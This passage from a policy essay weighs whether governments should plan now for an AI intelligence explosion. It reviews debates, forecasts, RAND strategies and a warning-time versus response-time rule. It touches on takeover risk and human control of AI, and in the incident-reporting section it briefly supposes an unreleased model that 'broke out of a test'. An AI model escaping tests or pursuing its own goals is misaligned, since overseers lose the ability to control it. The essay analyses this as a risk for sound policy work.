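Researchers in AI ethics have argued about this division for years. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed reconciling them through their shared interest in AI. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could affect how well people handle later ones, and people working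 on today's problems could use the futurists' forecasts and contingency plans.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels themselves, which combine four separate choices:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study current AI or much more advanced systems.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects or effects far in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones.
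- **Extremity:** whether to study harms of every size or concentrate on the largest.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. The two sides mostly disagreed about whether early work on the risk was important and likely to help.

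The four choices also show why "long-term" is now a poor label for an intelligence explosion. Laboratories already use AI to develop AI, and the effects could arrive within a few years. An analyst who leaves the subject out because it is still uncertain and possibly extreme should give those reasons rather than call it distant.

### Forecasts are too uncertain to plan on

The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. No one has ever set foot there, so people can hardly do useful work on the problem. A government that plans for a take-off in 2028 would have no past cases to learn from and might spend heavily on the wrong defences.

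Lindsay adds that forecasts such as *AI 2027* look precise but depend on dubious assumptions, and that companies and officials have reasons to exaggerate. But Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero", a very confident forecast that needs at least as much support as the ones Lindsay criticises. Someone who doesn't know when AGI will arrive can't assume that it is far away.

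Lindsay's main reason comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who said that computers "don't give a damn". On this view, AI cannot make moral commitments or take part in human institutions as people do, so it cannot replace human judgement in war. That may well be right about generals, but it is much less relevant to AI research, where a program can find a more efficient training method without caring about the result. Lindsay also defines AGI as a single system that surpasses people in all areas, but an intelligence explosion might need only AI that is extremely good at developing AI.

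The essay's criticism of careless writing is more persuasive. Lindsay finds predictions of both order and chaos, and of both certainty and ignorance, in a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and others. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so readers can draw whatever conclusion they like. Analysts can avoid this by saying which outcome they expect under which conditions.

Some analysts study AGI despite the uncertainty. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* acknowledges that AGI's timing, technology and consequences are unclear. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that leaders rarely get to choose their crises. The attacks of 11 September, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's plans. These examples are a good argument against planning only for events that seem likely, but planners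 still need rough probabilities to decide which unlikely ones to prepare for.

### Nobody can define superintelligence

Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, objects on grounds of analysis rather than timing. A definition such as "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is a placeholder, because it leaves out what the system could do. Arguments about such a system can turn into what he calls "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. One person proposes a defence against superintelligence, and another invents an ability that defeats it.

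Fearon argues that if an analyst may assume any ability that the laws of physics allow, no defence can work. The only rational policy would then be to destroy AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to acquire such powers would make little sense, because no safeguards could make even one's own government trustworthy enough to hold them.

This is a serious problem for scenarios that give AI whatever powers the plot requires. Fearon's solution is to ask what a superintelligence could not do. It could not travel faster than light, or say today whether there will be a war in 2028, because too many small and hidden events affect the answer. It could not work out the fairest health system, since people disagree about what is fair. A brilliant weapon design would still depend on thousands of decisions by people who want different things.

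Analysts can also study a take-off without defining its end point. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving without deciding what a superintelligence would be able to do. Growth models also leave the end point undefined, since they use the returns to research to describe a rate of progress.

Fearon's limits are most useful for questions about war and deterrence. They help less with the danger that AI systems might pursue their own goals, on which Fearon says he has no considered view. Someone who accepts the whole argument about nuclear weapons could still think a take-off dangerous because of that risk.

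### Talk of a race helps companies and can start one

Lindsay describes how several groups benefit from exaggeration. AI companies sell more if people think their products are about to become all-powerful, and safety rules that only large firms can afford would protect them from new competitors. Defence contractors and procurement offices benefit from the fear that China or Russia will win. The sums are large enough to influence what people say. Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $3 trillion in cumulative investment in American data centres by 2029.

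The talk can also be dangerous when it is sincere. In the same collection as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right.

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* makes a different criticism, that American security experts are preparing for the wrong contest. They imagine a sprint to AGI with a clear finish line, but the paper predicts a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies.

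Leaving the subject to companies would make the first problem worse, because no independent analysts would be checking their claims. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the London institute Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) recommends taking Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Rendall and colleagues likewise discuss superintelligence at length to argue against racing towards it.

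Careful wording can reduce the danger. An analyst can study the claim that AI may soon speed up its own development without endorsing the claim that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world. The second claim gives governments much more reason to race.

### Short horizons and lost credibility

A minister who wants advice for next year's budget may have no use for a paper on superintelligence. Analysts also depend on their reputations. If they warn of a 20 per cent chance of a take-off by a certain date, there will be no take-off four times out of five, even if they are perfectly calibrated. Officials may then remember a false alarm and ignore the next warning, which may be about something more ordinary.

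The short-horizon argument was stronger when most forecasts put take-off around the middle of the century. Because military procurement takes so long, a possible take-off around 2030 is now well within armed forces' planning period.

Conditional advice reduces the risk to credibility. "If laboratories automate most of their research, this export rule will stop working" can be good advice even if they never do. Exercises can make such advice more concrete. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's Day After AGI exercises, in which participants respond to an acute security crisis that is also a step towards transformative AI. The immediate crisis gives busy officials a reason to take part, and nobody has to forecast a date.

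### Measures that serve both purposes

Some policies are worth having whether or not a take-off happens. Better protection against the theft of model weights would keep criminals from using a stolen model for cyberattacks this year and make it harder for a rival state to steal an automated AI researcher later. People who disagree about which danger matters more can support the same protections. *Bridging the gap* calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for when people agree on what to do but differ about the reasons.

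Incident reporting is another example, although its usefulness depends on which models the law covers. A law limited to products on sale would cover a chatbot's dangerous medical advice but not an unreleased model that broke out of a test. Extending the law to models inside laboratories would cost little more and provide evidence about a possible take-off.

General resilience has a similar double use. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries will have to compete in a world of "normal AI accidents", and that a small advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive one over time. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) recommends starting with several "no-regret" steps.

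Other measures force a choice between guarding against a take-off and meeting other needs. The few engineers who understand frontier models can't investigate today's cyberattacks and design inspections for a future treaty at the same time. A pause on more capable models might reduce the danger of a take-off but also deprive defenders of tools for finding security flaws. Open-weight models let small companies and outside researchers work without permission from a large laboratory, but nobody can recall the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. In these cases a government has to judge how likely a take-off is, and deferring the question amounts to treating the chance as zero.

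### Comparing warning time with response time

As a working rule, deferring the question is safe when the warning time is longer than the response time. Warning time runs from the first sign strong enough to make governments act until it is too late to act. Response time is how long governments need to agree on a measure and put it into effect.

Suppose an international inspection regime takes two years to build. Governments can wait for a clear sign of take-off if it comes three years ahead, but if it comes only one year ahead, the regime will be a year late, whether take-off happens in 2030 or 2050. A distant date therefore lets governments postpone the work for a while, but doesn't make it safe to wait for a clear sign.

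Inspectors who started work in December 2026 would be ready at the end of 2028. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20 per cent, so a government that waits for proof runs roughly that risk of having no regime in place when the explosion comes. The full risk is higher, because a later explosion could also come with less than two years' warning.

But starting now would not remove that 20 per cent, since the regime would still be unfinished. An early start helps with take-offs that come after 2028 and give too little warning. Someone convinced that a take-off will come in 2027 has little reason to begin a two-year project and should prefer measures that work within weeks.

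A calculation with invented numbers shows how the forecast and the cost affect the decision. Say a take-off would cause a loss of 100 without inspections and 60 with them, and that half of all take-offs would give less than two years' warning. If there is a 15 per cent chance of a take-off between 2029 and 2035, starting now is worth:

0.15 × 0.5 × 40 = 3

The government should start if the loss from acting early is below 3. That loss includes the money spent and any harm done if early rules block useful systems or regulate the wrong thing.

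| Chance of a take-off in 2029–2035 | Value of starting now | If it costs 0.1 | If it costs 2 | If it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | Start | Wait | Wait |
| 15% | 3 | Start | Start | Wait |
| 40% | 8 | Start | Start | Start |

People with very different forecasts can agree that the cheapest measure is worthwhile, but not if they put the chance too low. At 0.1 per cent, which is closer to Lindsay's view, starting is worth only 0.02, less than even the cheapest measure costs.

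Governments can also shorten the response time by training inspectors, testing ways of monitoring chips and drafting an agreement, without yet restricting anyone. If this preparation cut the remaining work from two years to six months, a year's warning would be enough.

Some decisions can wait even longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers which problems people could leave until superintelligent AI can help solve them. It makes exceptions for problems that arise early and opportunities that close early. An agreement on how fast AI may improve itself belongs with these exceptions, because it has to be in force before superintelligent AI can help.

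### RAND's strategy of keeping options open

A 2026 RAND paper, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, proposes "Freedom of Action" as an alternative to both deferral and commitment. Under this approach, the United States would spend money now to keep many policies towards superintelligence available, because nobody yet knows which is best.

The spending would go on four things:

1. AI safety, tools that preserve human control, and preparing society for disruption.
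2. Monitoring frontier AI and computing power at home and abroad, and technology for verifying agreements.
3. Reform of the national security institutions.
4. Help for citizens, firms and officials to respond, including emergency plans.

The first two closely resemble the prerequisites that *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) had set out in March.

The policies to keep available differ widely. The United States might develop superintelligence jointly with China, seek a verified worldwide halt, or stop its own frontier development and, if necessary, destroy foreign programmes. If everything else failed, it would build self-sustaining settlements where some people might survive. The choice depends on five uncertainties.

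| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous to justify its benefits? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building advanced AI is more attractive | Restrain or suppress it, or find another way to protect civilisation |
| Can countries cooperate to hold back? | Agreements are possible | Only coercion can restrain development |
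| Can one actor gain a decisive strategic advantage? | Going it alone may make sense for a country that can keep its lead | Nobody can dictate terms to the rest |
| Can states suppress AI programmes at home or abroad? | Deterrence is possible | Others can press ahead despite the danger |

This plan is sensible under the warning-time rule because better monitoring would lengthen the warning, and verification technology and emergency plans would shorten the response time. It also requires less of governments than *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If the danger turned out to be small, the delay would have deprived the world of ten years of benefits.

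However, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that the RAND strategy would require the United States to spend a lot of money, and compares the country's present policy to putting everything into a car's engine and nothing into seatbelts, headlights or brakes. Reforming the security institutions while preparing a whole society for AI would also take up much of officials' attention. A government that could carry out only part of the plan would have to set priorities, which depend on the uncertainties the strategy is meant to avoid resolving.

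The options can also undermine one another. In a trust dilemma, China has less reason to hold back if Washington openly keeps the option of dominance and prepares to destroy foreign programmes. A rival might believe a firm commitment partly because it gives up flexibility.

A government also loses options while it waits. A worldwide halt becomes harder to enforce as more countries learn to build frontier models on fewer chips. The government may also learn the answers to some of the five questions too late to use them, since the clearest proof that a decisive strategic advantage is possible would be that someone had gained one.

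*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a related RAND plan, is narrower. It aims to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep long-term options available, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This would be easier to combine with reassuring China, but it leaves the pace of development to the companies.

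### Signs that should end a deferral

Keeping options open can turn into deferral with a larger budget if officials can always ask for more evidence. Analysts who set a take-off aside face the same temptation. Both should write down in advance what would change their minds, and set a date for checking. For an analyst whose conclusions depend on the pace of AI, any of these developments would be a good reason to reopen the question:

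- **A second speed-up.** Outside evaluators find that a leading laboratory's pace has doubled again without a matching rise in compute. METR's estimate for Anthropic already suggests one doubling.
- **Research without people.** AI makes highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers saw only "signs of life".
- **Shorter generations.** Several models in a row each take less time to develop than the one before, and AI does more of the work each time.
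- **A change in state behaviour.** Chinese firms stop releasing open-weight models, or Washington or Beijing starts a secret national project.
- **Less warning.** Laboratories withdraw evaluators' access, redact more of what they find, or keep their best models internal for much longer. Deferral then becomes riskier even if the technology has not changed.
- **A slower response.** Talks on inspections collapse, or a trial shows that verification would take five years to set up instead of two.
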